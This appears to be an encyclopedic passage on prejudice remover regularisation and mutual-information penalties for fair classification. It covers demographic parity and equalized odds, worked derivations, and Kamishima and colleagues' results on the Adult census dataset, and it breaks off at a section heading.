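# Prejudice remover regularization and mutual-information penalties for fair machine learning

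## Fairness criteria, mutual information and penalised training

A prejudice remover is a term added to a machine-learning model's training objective to make the model's predictions depend less on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The term grows with the mutual information between the predictions and the attribute, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero exactly when the two are independent. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) added such a term to logistic regression in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, after a preliminary version in 2011. Researchers have since extended the idea to neural networks, other definitions of fairness and many groups at once. However, lowering the measured dependence during training does not guarantee that the model's decisions will meet a fairness criterion.

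### Variables and criteria

A bank deciding on loans knows some features X of each applicant, such as income, occupation and postcode. It may also know the sensitive attribute S, here sex. The true outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank knows Y for past customers, whose records make up the training data. A model turns the features into a score, which is the probability it assigns to the favourable outcome. Comparing the score with a threshold, usually 0.5, gives the decision Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

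Deleting S from the data does not make the decisions independent of it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain why in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Many features that are each slightly correlated with S can together predict it with high accuracy, and a model trained without S uses them in its place. Sometimes one column is enough, such as the "relationship" field often found in census records, whose values include "husband" and "wife", which indicate sex.

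So the usual criteria constrain what comes out of the model, whatever went in. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1)

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap, which the early papers call the Calders-Verwer score. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives. Equalized odds, also called separation, requires Ŷ to be independent of S among people with the same true outcome:

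P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity applies the equalized odds condition only to cases with y = 1. In lending, where y = 1 means repayment, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The rule does not constrain approval rates for people who would default.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The bank approves 45 of those 60 men and 30 of those 40 women, both 75%, so equal opportunity holds. It also approves 8 of the 40 men who would default and 12 of the 60 women who would default, both 20%, so equalized odds holds too. In total, 53 men and 42 women get loans, so demographic parity fails, with a parity gap of 11 percentage points.

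Choosing different applicants would not have avoided this. Suppose a bank approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would not, and t and f are the same for both sexes. Each group's approval rate is then f + (t − f) × (the group's repayment rate). If repayment rates differ, the approval rates match only if t = f, in which case the decision carries no information about repayment. *Classification* proves this in general, for any score and a yes-or-no outcome. Anyone who adds a fairness penalty therefore has to pick a criterion first.

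Hardt and colleagues give two reasons against demographic parity. A bank can satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. And when repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, which equalized odds always allows. Some people favour demographic parity because they hold that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. Also, if Y itself records past injustice, equal error rates with respect to Y are weak evidence of fairness. According to *Classification*, many papers also pursue demographic parity because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

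Both kinds of independence can apply to scores as well as decisions. If the distribution of scores is the same in every group, any single threshold gives decisions that satisfy demographic parity. Parity at one threshold does not imply that the distributions are the same, and using a separate threshold for each group can break parity even when they are.

### Where to intervene

A developer who wants to meet one of these criteria can change the data, the training or the finished model.

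Pre-processing changes the data by transforming the features into a new representation that, as a whole, is independent of S. The predictions of any model later trained on this representation are also independent of S, because calculations on a variable cannot add information about S (the data processing inequality). The person who transforms the data therefore doesn't need to know what the model is for.

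Post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the best such rule for equalized odds from the joint distribution of score, S and Y, without access to X or retraining. Equalized odds can require some randomness. For example, a person whose score falls in a certain range might get a loan with some probability between 0 and 1. Equal opportunity does not require randomness. The common objection is that the method explicitly treats people with the same score differently because of their group.

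Prejudice removers belong to the third kind, which builds the fairness criterion into training. *Classification* says this approach has the potential for the highest utility, since the optimiser can consider both accuracy and fairness as it searches over models. However, it requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline, and a technique for one class of models may not suit another.

### Entropy and mutual information

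To put a fairness criterion into training one needs a number that measures how badly a model violates it. Information theory supplies one. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has entropy 0.

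Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when the other becomes known:

I(Ŷ;S) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | S) = Σ P(ŷ,s) ln [ P(ŷ,s) / (P(ŷ) P(s)) ]

Here H(Ŷ | S) is the entropy of the decision within each group, averaged over the groups. The fraction inside the logarithm is the rate at which a decision and a group occur together, divided by the rate expected if they were independent.

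The mutual information I(Ŷ;S) is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. Grouping the terms of its sum by the value of S gives an average, weighted by group size, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each group's distribution of decisions and the overall distribution. For two distributions a and b, this divergence is Σ a ln(a/b). Since ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, taking x = b/a shows that the divergence is never negative and is zero only if a and b are the same. The average is therefore zero exactly when every group has the same distribution of decisions as the population. For a yes-or-no decision, the rate of favourable decisions determines the distribution, so this condition means equal rates across groups, which is demographic parity. The argument works for any number of groups.

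Conditional mutual information does the same job for equalized odds. It measures the dependence between Ŷ and S separately among people with each true outcome, then averages:

I(Ŷ;S | Y) = Σ P(y) Σ P(ŷ,s | y) ln [ P(ŷ,s | y) / (P(ŷ | y) P(s | y)) ]

The outer sum runs over y and the inner one over ŷ and s. The total is zero exactly when decisions are independent of S within each outcome. Equal opportunity uses only the inner sum for y = 1.

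### A worked example

Kamishima and colleagues begin their paper with the income figures in Adult, a set of US census records that is the field's standard test case. About two thirds of the records are of men. About 30% of the men have a high income, compared with 11% of the women, a gap of 0.19. The overall rate of high income is 2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.11, or 0.237. These figures show the dependence between sex, S, and the true income label, Y, so a perfect predictor would show the same dependence.

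| Group and income | Actual share | Share if independent | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.047 |
| Men, low | 0.467 | 0.509 | −0.040 |
| Women, high | 0.037 | 0.079 | −0.028 |
| Women, low | 0.297 | 0.254 | 0.046 |

Each contribution is the actual share times the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the independent one. The contributions add up to about 0.025 nats (0.0245 with less rounding). Dividing this sum by the square root of H(Y) × H(S), which is 0.590, gives about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kamishima and colleagues compute both versions from a model's predictions on a sample and call them the prejudice index and the normalized prejudice index.

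Men in these data are nearly three times as likely as women to have a high income, yet the mutual information is only 0.04 on a scale up to 1. The value is small because mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two rates, as a short derivation shows.

Write q for P(S=1), p for the overall rate P(Y=1), and g for the gap. Since p is the weighted average of the two group rates, the rate in group 1 lies (1 − q)g above p and the rate in group 0 lies qg below it. For a group whose rate differs from p by a small amount d, the first-order terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence cancel, and what remains is about d² / (2p(1 − p)). Averaging d² over the two groups gives q(1 − q)²g² + (1 − q)q²g², which simplifies to q(1 − q)g². Hence

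I(Y;S) ≈ P(S=1) P(S=0) × gap² / (2 P(Y=1) P(Y=0))

With the census figures, the formula gives 0.222 × 0.0361 / 0.361, or about 0.022, compared with the exact value of 0.0245. The same formula holds for decisions, with Ŷ in place of Y.

Halving the gap to 9.5 points, with the overall rate fixed, cuts the exact mutual information to 0.0058 nats, a little under a quarter of its original value. If training removes 96% of the original mutual information, 0.001 nats remain. Rates of 25% for men and 21% for women give that same value, so about a fifth of the original gap would still be there. A paper that reports only the mutual information can therefore make a moderate improvement look very large.

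Mutual information is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. *f-FERM* (2023), a paper on a training framework for fair models, shows that driving such a divergence to zero guarantees independence, so other members of the family share the property that makes mutual information useful here. The paper also proves that one of them, which sums squared differences instead of logarithms, is an upper bound on the violation of demographic parity. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this divergence is exactly twice the approximation just derived.

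### Penalised training

Ordinary training looks for the model weights w with the smallest prediction loss. In logistic regression the loss for one person is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model that gave 0.9 to the true outcome incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.3. Penalised training minimises a sum instead:

total(w) = prediction loss(w) + η × penalty(w)

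The developer chooses the penalty weight η. Setting η = 0 gives ordinary training, and increasing η penalises dependence on S more heavily relative to errors.

Gradient descent, the standard way to minimise such a sum, starts from some initial weights and computes the slope of the total with respect to each of them. It moves every weight a small step downhill and repeats until the slopes are close to zero. The total's slope is the slope of the prediction loss plus η times the slope of the penalty, so each step is a compromise between the two. For example, married men in income data often have high incomes, so the prediction loss pushes up the weight on "husband". But raising that weight raises only men's scores, so the penalty pushes it down in proportion to η, and training stops where the two pushes cancel.

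A penalty sets a price on dependence and no upper limit. Let g₀ be the gap of the model without a penalty, and suppose, as a rough picture, that the prediction loss rises by a(g − g₀)² when training moves the gap to g, while the penalty is bg², in line with the quadratic approximation. The total is smallest at

g = a g₀ / (a + ηb)

The gap halves when ηb equals a and falls to a tenth of its original size when ηb is nine times a. Under these assumptions, no finite η brings the gap to zero, because the penalty's slope shrinks as the gap closes while the prediction loss still pushes the gap wider. A developer can't tell from η alone what gap will result, and so has to train with several values and measure the gap in each model.

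In *MIFair*, a later generalisation of the prejudice remover, Monnier, George and colleagues describe the penalised model as approximating a modified distribution, close to the one in the data but with less dependence on S. They consider some loss of accuracy on the training data acceptable, or even desirable, if the data are biased.

Gradient descent needs slopes, but the parity gap of decisions has zero slope almost everywhere, because a small change in a weight leaves every decision the same unless a score crosses the threshold. Penalties therefore use a surrogate, a smooth function that replaces the quantity of interest. In a prejudice remover, the surrogate is a mutual information computed from scores. For logistic regression on a table of records, averaging the scores over each group is enough to compute it. Large neural networks trained on small batches need more elaborate estimates.

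### The Adult data set

Most of the evidence on these methods comes at least partly from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) dataset. It contains 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database. Each record has 14 features, including age, education, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, and fairness papers treat a high income as the favourable outcome.

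Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, report that 66.9% of the people in the data are men and that low incomes outnumber high ones by about three to one. A rule that always predicts low income is therefore right about 76% of the time. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, report 85% accuracy for a standard logistic regression, so learning from the 14 features adds about nine percentage points.

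The constant rule, with its 76% accuracy, also has zero mutual information with S. It satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity by giving nobody a favourable decision. If a strong penalty brings a model's accuracy down to 77%, the model may have become fair mostly by giving almost nobody a favourable decision. The parity gap alone will not reveal this, because a model that predicts high income for 2% of the records, all of them men's, has a gap of only three points.

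Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult data set from the original census survey to see how much its $50,000 income threshold matters. The median income in 1994 was $26,000. The threshold sits at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so nearly everyone in these two groups has the same label. As a result, logistic regression is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall, although machine-learning models often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and applied three fairness methods, one that changes the data, one that changes the training and one that adjusts the finished model. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult can therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by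 making a model fairer.

Results on Adult are also hard to compare because studies do not all use the same records. Le Quy and colleagues found that many researchers drop the 3,620 records with missing values, while others keep them or do not make clear what they did. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that undocumented choices of this sort are common across the field, and that researchers often omit minority groups.

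Ding and colleagues offered replacements drawn from newer census surveys. Their income task for 2018 has 1.66 million records. Predicting the same outcome for everyone is correct for 63.1% of them and logistic regression is correct for 77.1%, which leaves more room to distinguish a useful model from a constant prediction. According to *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), studies still commonly rely on a few old data sets such as Adult, despite their contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes.

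## The first prejudice remover, 2010 to 2012

Kamishima and colleagues built the prejudice remover to solve a problem that the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer had posed in 2010 in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. The paper's abstract, reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), concerns training data whose labels come from biased decisions, such as those of people who discriminated by sex or race. A company that naively trained a model on such labels would risk huge fines under anti-discrimination laws. Calders and Verwer therefore wanted decisions that were independent of S even when the labels were not.

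### A gap that grew during training

They tested on the Adult dataset, where the recorded incomes have a parity gap of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier trained on these records had a gap of about 0.34 in its decisions. Deleting sex from the data and retraining reduced the gap only to 0.28, still well above the gap in the data.

Naive Bayes starts from the overall odds of a high income and multiplies them by one factor for each feature. The factor is the share of high earners who have the person's value of that feature, divided by the share of low earners who have it. Verwer and Calders report these shares for sex in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* (2013). Women make up 15.0% of the high earners and 38.8% of the low earners, so being a woman multiplies the odds by 0.39. Being a man multiplies them by 0.850/0.612, or 1.39. The overall odds are 0.317, so if sex were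 the only feature, the classifier would give women an 11% probability of a high income and men a 31% probability, matching the rates in the data.

Naive Bayes counts the same information twice when two features carry it, because it assumes that features are independent of one another once income is known. Suppose a second column repeated each person's sex. The model would apply the factor for sex twice, which would lower women's probability to 4.5% and raise men's to 38%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 33. Adult has no exact copy of the sex column, but the "relationship" column comes close because it includes husbands and wives, and occupation also differs between men and women. Deleting the sex column removes its factor but leaves the factors for relationship and occupation.

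Kamishima and colleagues explain the growth differently. They argue that learning algorithms generalise by discarding rare patterns, and that women with high incomes are one such pattern, at about 4% of the records. This may play a part, but logistic regression also generalises, and in their experiment its decisions had a gap of 0.189, the same as in the data. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it does not count the same evidence twice. This suggests that double counting caused most of the growth in naive Bayes.

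S can still influence a model's decisions after it is deleted from the data. Calders and Verwer called this the red-lining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods where many people from minorities lived. A lender who never records race but uses addresses can produce the same result. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) describe a case from online advertising that Latanya Sweeney documented in 2013. Searches for people's full names brought up advertisements mentioning arrest records more often when the first name was more common among people of African descent. The system had chosen the advertisements that users clicked on most, without being given information about race.

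In their 2013 chapter, Verwer and Calders repeated the experiment on Adult's separate test file. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their naive Bayes classifier had a gap of only 0.14, smaller than in the data. But it predicted a high income for just 15% of people, when 24% had one, and fewer favourable decisions leave less room for a gap. When they lowered the threshold until the classifier predicted a high income for 24%, the gap rose to 0.23. Without sex as an input, it was 0.21, even though they had also replaced "wife" with "husband" in the relationship column.

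The errors were also unequal. Among people who really had high incomes, the adjusted classifier rejected 54% of the women and 32% of the men. Deleting sex from the data changed these figures to 51% and 33%. Verwer and Calders argue that deletion makes matters worse, because the discrimination continues less visibly and is much harder to correct without S in the data. Deleting every feature that correlates with sex would remove the discrimination, but a bank would then lose occupation, which helps considerably to predict who will repay.

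### Three causes of unfairness

Kamishima and colleagues divided the possible sources of unfair decisions into prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy.

Prejudice is statistical dependence between S and either the predictions or the other features. It is the only one of the three that their method is meant to remove.

Underestimation happens when a model trained on a finite sample treats a group worse than the sample itself would justify. Even if an algorithm would become fair given unlimited data, they argue, that is little comfort to someone it treats badly today, and people may suspect that the bad treatment is deliberate. They measure underestimation with the Hellinger distance, which compares the joint distribution of prediction and group under the model with the one in the training data:

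UEI = √( ½ Σ (√P_model(y,s) − √P_data(y,s))² )

The sum runs over the combinations of outcome and group. The index is 0 if the two distributions are the same and can't exceed 1, whereas a Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite. The index doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a model that favours women more than the data do scores as badly as one that favours them less. A successful fairness penalty will therefore usually raise the index.

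The first version of the work (Kamishima and Akaho, 2011, in *Fairness-Aware Learning*) gives the jump from 0.19 to 0.34 as an example of underestimation. That term doesn't quite fit if double counting caused the jump, because more data would not correct a false independence assumption.

Negative legacy is unfairness already in the training data. A bank that has long refused members of a minority without assessing them will have few records of them, so the sample is unrepresentative. If the bank instead assessed them and turned down people it should have approved, the labels are wrong. Kamishima and colleagues think both problems are hard to detect from the data alone. A developer who had a small set of records with fair labels could use it to correct what a model learns from the larger set.

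### Three kinds of prejudice

Prejudice can be direct, indirect or latent. In the equations below, Ŷ is the model's prediction, X contains the features other than S, and each ε is a separate source of random noise.

Direct prejudice means that the model uses S itself. If it does not, its prediction depends on the person only through X, and the joint distribution factorises:

P(Ŷ,X,S) = M(Ŷ | X) P(S | X) P(X)

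where M is the model. Ŷ and S are then independent given X. Direct prejudice is a failure of this condition, and deleting S from the model's inputs is enough to cure it.

Indirect prejudice is dependence between Ŷ and S, however it arises. The paper's example has a single numerical feature:

Ŷ = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂

The prediction doesn't use S, so there is no direct prejudice, and deleting S would change nothing. But Ŷ and S both depend on X. If X has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.1, the correlation between Ŷ and S is 1/1.1, or 0.91. To remove indirect prejudice, a model must make Ŷ independent of S, which for a yes-or-no decision is demographic parity.

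Latent prejudice is dependence between X and S that never reaches the prediction. Suppose X consists of two independent parts, X₁ and X₂, with

Ŷ = X₁ + ε₁ and S = X₂ + ε₂

The prediction is independent of S, but X₂ still reveals information about S. (The paper writes X as the sum X₁ + X₂, but its claim that Ŷ and S are also independent given X requires X to be the pair of X₁ and X₂, because once a sum is known, each part gives information about the other.) A rule that forbids any use of certain information might prohibit even this case. Satisfying it would require both X and Ŷ to be independent of S, which pre-processing methods try to achieve. Kamishima and colleagues considered such rules rare and focused on indirect prejudice.

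The prejudice index measures prejudice as the mutual information between the prediction Ŷ and the sensitive attribute S. Dividing the index by the entropy H(Ŷ) gives the share of the uncertainty about the prediction that S accounts for. Dividing it by H(S) gives the share of the uncertainty about S that seeing the prediction removes. The normalized index is the geometric mean of the two shares. The second share measures leaked information, and according to the paper, privacy researchers use mutual information in the same way.

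### Turning the index into a penalty

The model is logistic regression with a separate set of weights for each group. For a person with features x in group s the score is

M(1 | x,s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x·w_s))

Here x·w_s is the log-odds, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The model uses different weights for men and women, so it needs S at prediction time and has direct prejudice by the paper's definition.

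Training minimises

total = −Σᵢ ln M(yᵢ | xᵢ,sᵢ) + η R + (λ/2) Σ_s ‖w_s‖²

The first part is the prediction loss, summed over the people i in the training data. R is the fairness penalty, and η sets its strength. The last part is the standard L2 term, which penalises large model weights to limit overfitting, and λ sets its strength.

R comes from the prejudice index in four steps. The index starts out as a sum over predictions and groups:

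PI = Σ P̂(y,s) ln [ P̂(y,s) / (P̂(y) P̂(s)) ]

The hats mark probabilities estimated from the model's scores and the people in the sample. The first step writes P̂(y,s) outside the logarithm as an average of the model's scores, which turns the sum over groups into a sum over people, divided by their number n. The second step drops n, which only rescales the penalty, so that R grows with the size of the data set as the prediction loss does. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P̂(s) then leaves P̂(y | s) / P̂(y) inside the logarithm.

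The last step deals with P̂(y | s), the probability that the model predicts y for a typical member of group s. Computing it exactly means adding up the model's predictions over every possible combination of features, each weighted by its frequency in the group. With 13 features of five values each there would be 1.2 billion combinations. Kamishima and colleagues use the people in the data instead. Their P̂(1 | s) is the average score in group s, and their P̂(1) is the average score over everyone. The result is

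R = Σᵢ Σ_y M(y | xᵢ,sᵢ) ln [ P̂(y | sᵢ) / P̂(y) ]

The logarithm is the same for everyone in a group, so the scores in front of it simply add up. With n_s people in group s, an average score m_s there and an average score m overall,

R = Σ_s n_s { m_s ln(m_s/m) + (1 − m_s) ln[(1 − m_s)/(1 − m)] }

This is n times a plug-in estimate of the mutual information. It does not depend on logistic regression, so the penalty works for any model that produces a probability for each person.

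Take six people, three with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and three from another group with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and the overall average is 0.5. The first group contributes

3 × [0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5)] = 3 × (0.2355 − 0.1532) = 0.247

and the second contributes the same by symmetry. R is therefore about 0.49, or 0.082 per person. Both entropies are ln 2 here, so the normalized index is 0.082/0.693, or 0.12.

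Differentiating R shows what it does in training. Its slope with respect to one person's score is

ln[m_s/(1 − m_s)] − ln[m/(1 − m)]

so it is the same for everyone in a group. In the example it is 0.85 in the first group and −0.85 in the second, and gradient descent lowers the one set of scores and raises the other. The scores don't all move equally, because a logistic score responds to a change in log-odds in proportion to score × (1 − score). This factor is 0.24 for the person at 0.6 and 0.16 for the person at 0.8. The pressure is greatest on people about whom the model is least certain.

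Kamishima and colleagues first fit an ordinary logistic regression to each group separately, then minimise the total objective with the conjugate gradient method. This method is related to gradient descent, but it chooses each new direction to avoid undoing the progress made along earlier ones.

### The shortcut that failed in 2011

The 2011 versions had estimated P̂(y | s) with less computation, by averaging the features in each group and computing the score of a hypothetical person with those average features. Kamishima and colleagues report that they could not get good approximations this way.

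The reason is that the score of an average person can be far from the average score. In a group of two people with log-odds of 10 and −6, the scores are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the average score is 0.50. A person with the group's average log-odds of 2 would score 0.88.

The shortcut can also make the penalty negative, which breaks its most important property, since a true mutual information is never below zero. If the example had a second group of two people, with log-odds of −10 and 6, that group's average score would also be about 0.50, so the correct penalty would be practically zero. But the shortcut assigns the groups probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the 2011 formula gives about −0.43 per person. Moving the two average people further apart makes the penalty even more negative, so it can reward a model for separating the groups.

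Kamishima and Akaho's results on Adult look like this kind of failure. At η = 1, the accuracy was 0.843 and the gap was 0.110, smaller than the corrected method later produced at a similar accuracy. At η = 2, the accuracy fell to 0.756 and the gap rose to 0.444, more than twice the gap with no penalty. At η = 10, the accuracy was 0.588 and the gap was −0.297, so women received favourable decisions more often than men. Kamishima and Akaho suspected numerical instability and were still looking for the cause.

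The same paper also tested a penalty called the "unfairness hater", which rewarded the model for being far from the most unfair model possible, one trained beforehand to predict income from sex alone. Distance was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, so beyond a certain η the reward outweighed the prediction loss. At η = 1 the model's accuracy was 0.696 and its gap was 0.400, and at higher values it gave everyone the same decision. A model can be very far from the unfair one without being fair, and the 2012 paper omits this penalty.

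### Results on Adult

For the 2012 experiment, Kamishima and colleagues used the 16,281 records in Adult's test file, with sex as S and 13 other features, which they converted into categories. They set λ to 1 and used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the records, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing. Every figure is the mean of the five results.

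| Method | Accuracy | Normalized index | Parity gap | Prejudice per unit of useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.052 | 0.189 | 0.210 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.049 | 0.184 | 0.199 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.042 | 0.143 | 0.191 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.162 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.394 |
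| Naive Bayes | 0.822 | 0.112 | 0.332 | 0.490 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.072 | 0.267 | 0.311 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | 0.000004 | −0.002 | 0.00002 |

Deleting sex from logistic regression hardly changed the results, as expected from the red-lining effect. Kamishima and Akaho had earlier reported a gap of −0.031 for the same kind of model on the same records, also with an accuracy of 0.850, and had concluded that it showed almost no red-lining effect. The 2012 paper does not explain the change. The later figure is much more consistent with the effect of deleting sex from naive Bayes.

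The gap, the index and accuracy all fell as the penalty's weight η rose. By Verwer and Calders's counts, always predicting a low income is correct 76.4% of the time on this file. Logistic regression is 8.7 percentage points more accurate than that baseline. The prejudice remover is 3.7 points above the baseline at η = 15 and half a point above it at η = 30.

The last column divides the prejudice index by the mutual information between the predictions and the true labels. This ratio measures how much the predictions depend on sex per unit of correct information about income, so lower is better. It improved up to η = 15, then more than doubled by η = 30, the strongest penalty, where it was worse than with no penalty. Between η = 15 and η = 30, the normalized index fell by 29%, but the normalized information about income fell by 71%.

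The table also suggests that the gap closed because the model predicted a high income for fewer people. For a given gap, the index depends on how many people receive a favourable decision, so the two figures give a rough estimate of that number. By this estimate, logistic regression without sex predicted a high income for about 20% of people, and the prejudice remover did so for about 14% at η = 5 and only 4% or 5% at η = 15. In the data, 24% of people have a high income. The paper's underestimation indices for η = 5 and η = 15, 0.088 and 0.212, closely fit these estimates.

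At η = 15, the model probably gave a favourable decision to about 6% of men and 1% of women. The gap is only five percentage points, but men were five or six times as likely as women to get a favourable decision, compared with nearly three times in the data and about three and a half times under logistic regression without a penalty. Much of the fall in the gap came from refusing nearly everyone. Verwer and Calders corrected for this effect by moving the threshold, but the 2012 experiment did not.

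The gap of 0.010 at η = 30 is even less reliable. It is the mean of five signed gaps, so a fold that favours men can cancel one that favours women. A single model with a one-point gap could have an index as high as 0.017 only if it predicted a high income for fewer than about 1% of people. Its underestimation index would then be about 0.3, but the paper reports 0.191. Most likely, the five models differed considerably and some favoured women.

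Kamishima and colleagues correctly note that at η = 5 their method beat naive Bayes without the sex feature on both accuracy and the index, but logistic regression without any penalty did too.

### The two-naive-Bayes method

The strongest competitor was the method that had worked best for Calders and Verwer. It trains one naive Bayes model on the men and another on the women, so neither can learn that women earn less than men. The women's model still starts from lower odds of a high income, but a simple loop then removes the remaining gap.

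The loop applies both models to the data and measures the gap between their decisions for men and women. While men are ahead, it raises the starting odds for women by a small step if the models together predict fewer high incomes than the data contain, and lowers the starting odds for men if they predict at least as many. It repeats these steps until the gap closes. Alternating between the two adjustments keeps the total number of favourable decisions close to its original level, so the loop can't close the gap by refusing everyone.

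On Adult, this method reached an accuracy of 0.813 with a normalized index of about 4 in a million. The prejudice remover at η = 15 was less accurate and still had a gap of five points. It was more accurate than this method only at small values of η, where most of the gap remained. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledged that the prejudice remover was less efficient at removing prejudice. In 2017 they attributed this to the loop's use of actual decisions, whereas the penalty uses probabilities.

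Verwer and Calders also reached parity by a simpler method, giving a single naive Bayes model a lower threshold for women and a higher one for men. Among people with high incomes, the model then rejected 17% of the women and 54% of the men, almost the reverse of the original figures. They call this positive discrimination and warn that some countries forbid it. If the recorded incomes reflect discrimination, the true difference in errors is smaller, but nobody knows which labels are unfair. They still regard assuming equal treatment, with care, as a lesser evil than blindly applying a model that may discriminate.

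### A test with two features

Kamishima and colleagues thought their method could adjust each person's score according to his or her own circumstances, an advantage that the Adult results did not show. They argued that a penalty on the weights can reduce the influence of features that depend on S and keep the features that don't. The two-naive-Bayes loop instead raises the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. In credit scoring, it would raise the scores of all members of a disadvantaged group together, although some are much better able to repay than others.

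They built an artificial data set of 20,000 people to demonstrate this. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 with equal probability and has a random number ε drawn from the standard normal distribution. The first feature, a, is ε. The second, b, is ε + 1 in group 1 and ε − 1 in group 0. The outcome is favourable if a + b is at least zero. Both features are equally useful for predicting the outcome, but only b depends on the group.

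Since a + b equals 2ε + 1 in group 1 and 2ε − 1 in group 0, the outcome is favourable when ε is above −0.5 in group 1 and above 0.5 in group 0. The rates of favourable outcomes are therefore 69% and 31%. A model that applies the same cut-off on ε to both groups satisfies demographic parity. With any cut-off between −0.5 and 0.5, it is correct about 81% of the time, which is the highest accuracy a model with equal rates can reach.

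The prejudice remover came much closer to the two-naive-Bayes method here than it had on Adult. As evidence of how it did so, the paper gives the learned weights:

| | Weight on a | Weight on b | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, η = 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.03 |
| Group 1, η = 0 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.06 |
| Group 0, η = 150 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 |
| Group 1, η = 150 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 |

Kamishima and colleagues observe that at η = 150 the weights on b are smaller in size than those on a, and conclude that the method tries to ignore features that depend on S. But −53.0 is hardly a sign of ignoring something. Substituting the definitions of a and b shows what the model does. In group 0 the log-odds are

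55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6

and in group 1 they are 2.0ε − 0.5. The large numbers almost cancel. What remains is practically the same rule for both groups, with a cut-off at ε = 0.26 in one and 0.25 in the other, so about 40% of each group gets a favourable decision. The penalty did produce parity.

This test did not demonstrate the claimed advantage. Within a group, a and b differ only by a constant, so they put people in the same order. A method that raises or lowers the whole group's scores and one that chooses between features will therefore favour the same people. The individual weights mean little for the same reason. Weights of 1.15 on each feature and a constant of 0.55 would give everyone in group 0 the same score as before. The L2 term is much smaller for these weights, so unless it was switched off for this test, training stopped before reaching a minimum.

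The argument about credit scoring may still hold for other data. Testing it would require features that rank the members of a group differently, with some features related to S and others not. Even then, the prejudice remover can close a gap by changing only the separate constant it has for each group, which has the same effect as the two-naive-Bayes loop. Kamishima and colleagues also say that if the members of the disadvantaged group are all about equally able to repay, their method can't reduce prejudice without losing accuracy, whereas the loop still works.

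### Limits of the 2012 method

On the artificial data, the results became unstable when η exceeded 200. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the objective. The prediction loss and the L2 term are convex, or bowl-shaped, so downhill steps lead to the lowest point from any start. The fairness penalty is not convex, and a large η adds many local minima, where every small step leads uphill although a better solution exists elsewhere. Training can get stuck in one, and a small change in the data or the starting weights can lead to a different model. The researchers planned to try other measures of independence that might avoid the problem.

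The method also requires S to have only a few possible values, because each value needs its own set of weights and enough people for a reliable average score. If S combined sex, race and religion, many combinations would contain only a handful of people. If S were continuous, almost everyone would be in a group of one, whose average is that person's score, and the penalty would count any difference between two people's scores as prejudice.

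## Equal scores but unequal decisions, 2013 to 2018

On the Adult dataset, the two-naive-Bayes loop had closed the parity gap almost completely, while the prejudice remover had left a gap of five points and was less accurate. Kamishima and colleagues sought to explain the difference in a 2013 workshop paper and then in a journal article that appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018. They concluded that their penalty had been equalising the wrong quantity. It brings the groups' average scores together, but groups with the same average score can still receive very different decisions.

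### A penalty of zero and a gap of 50 points

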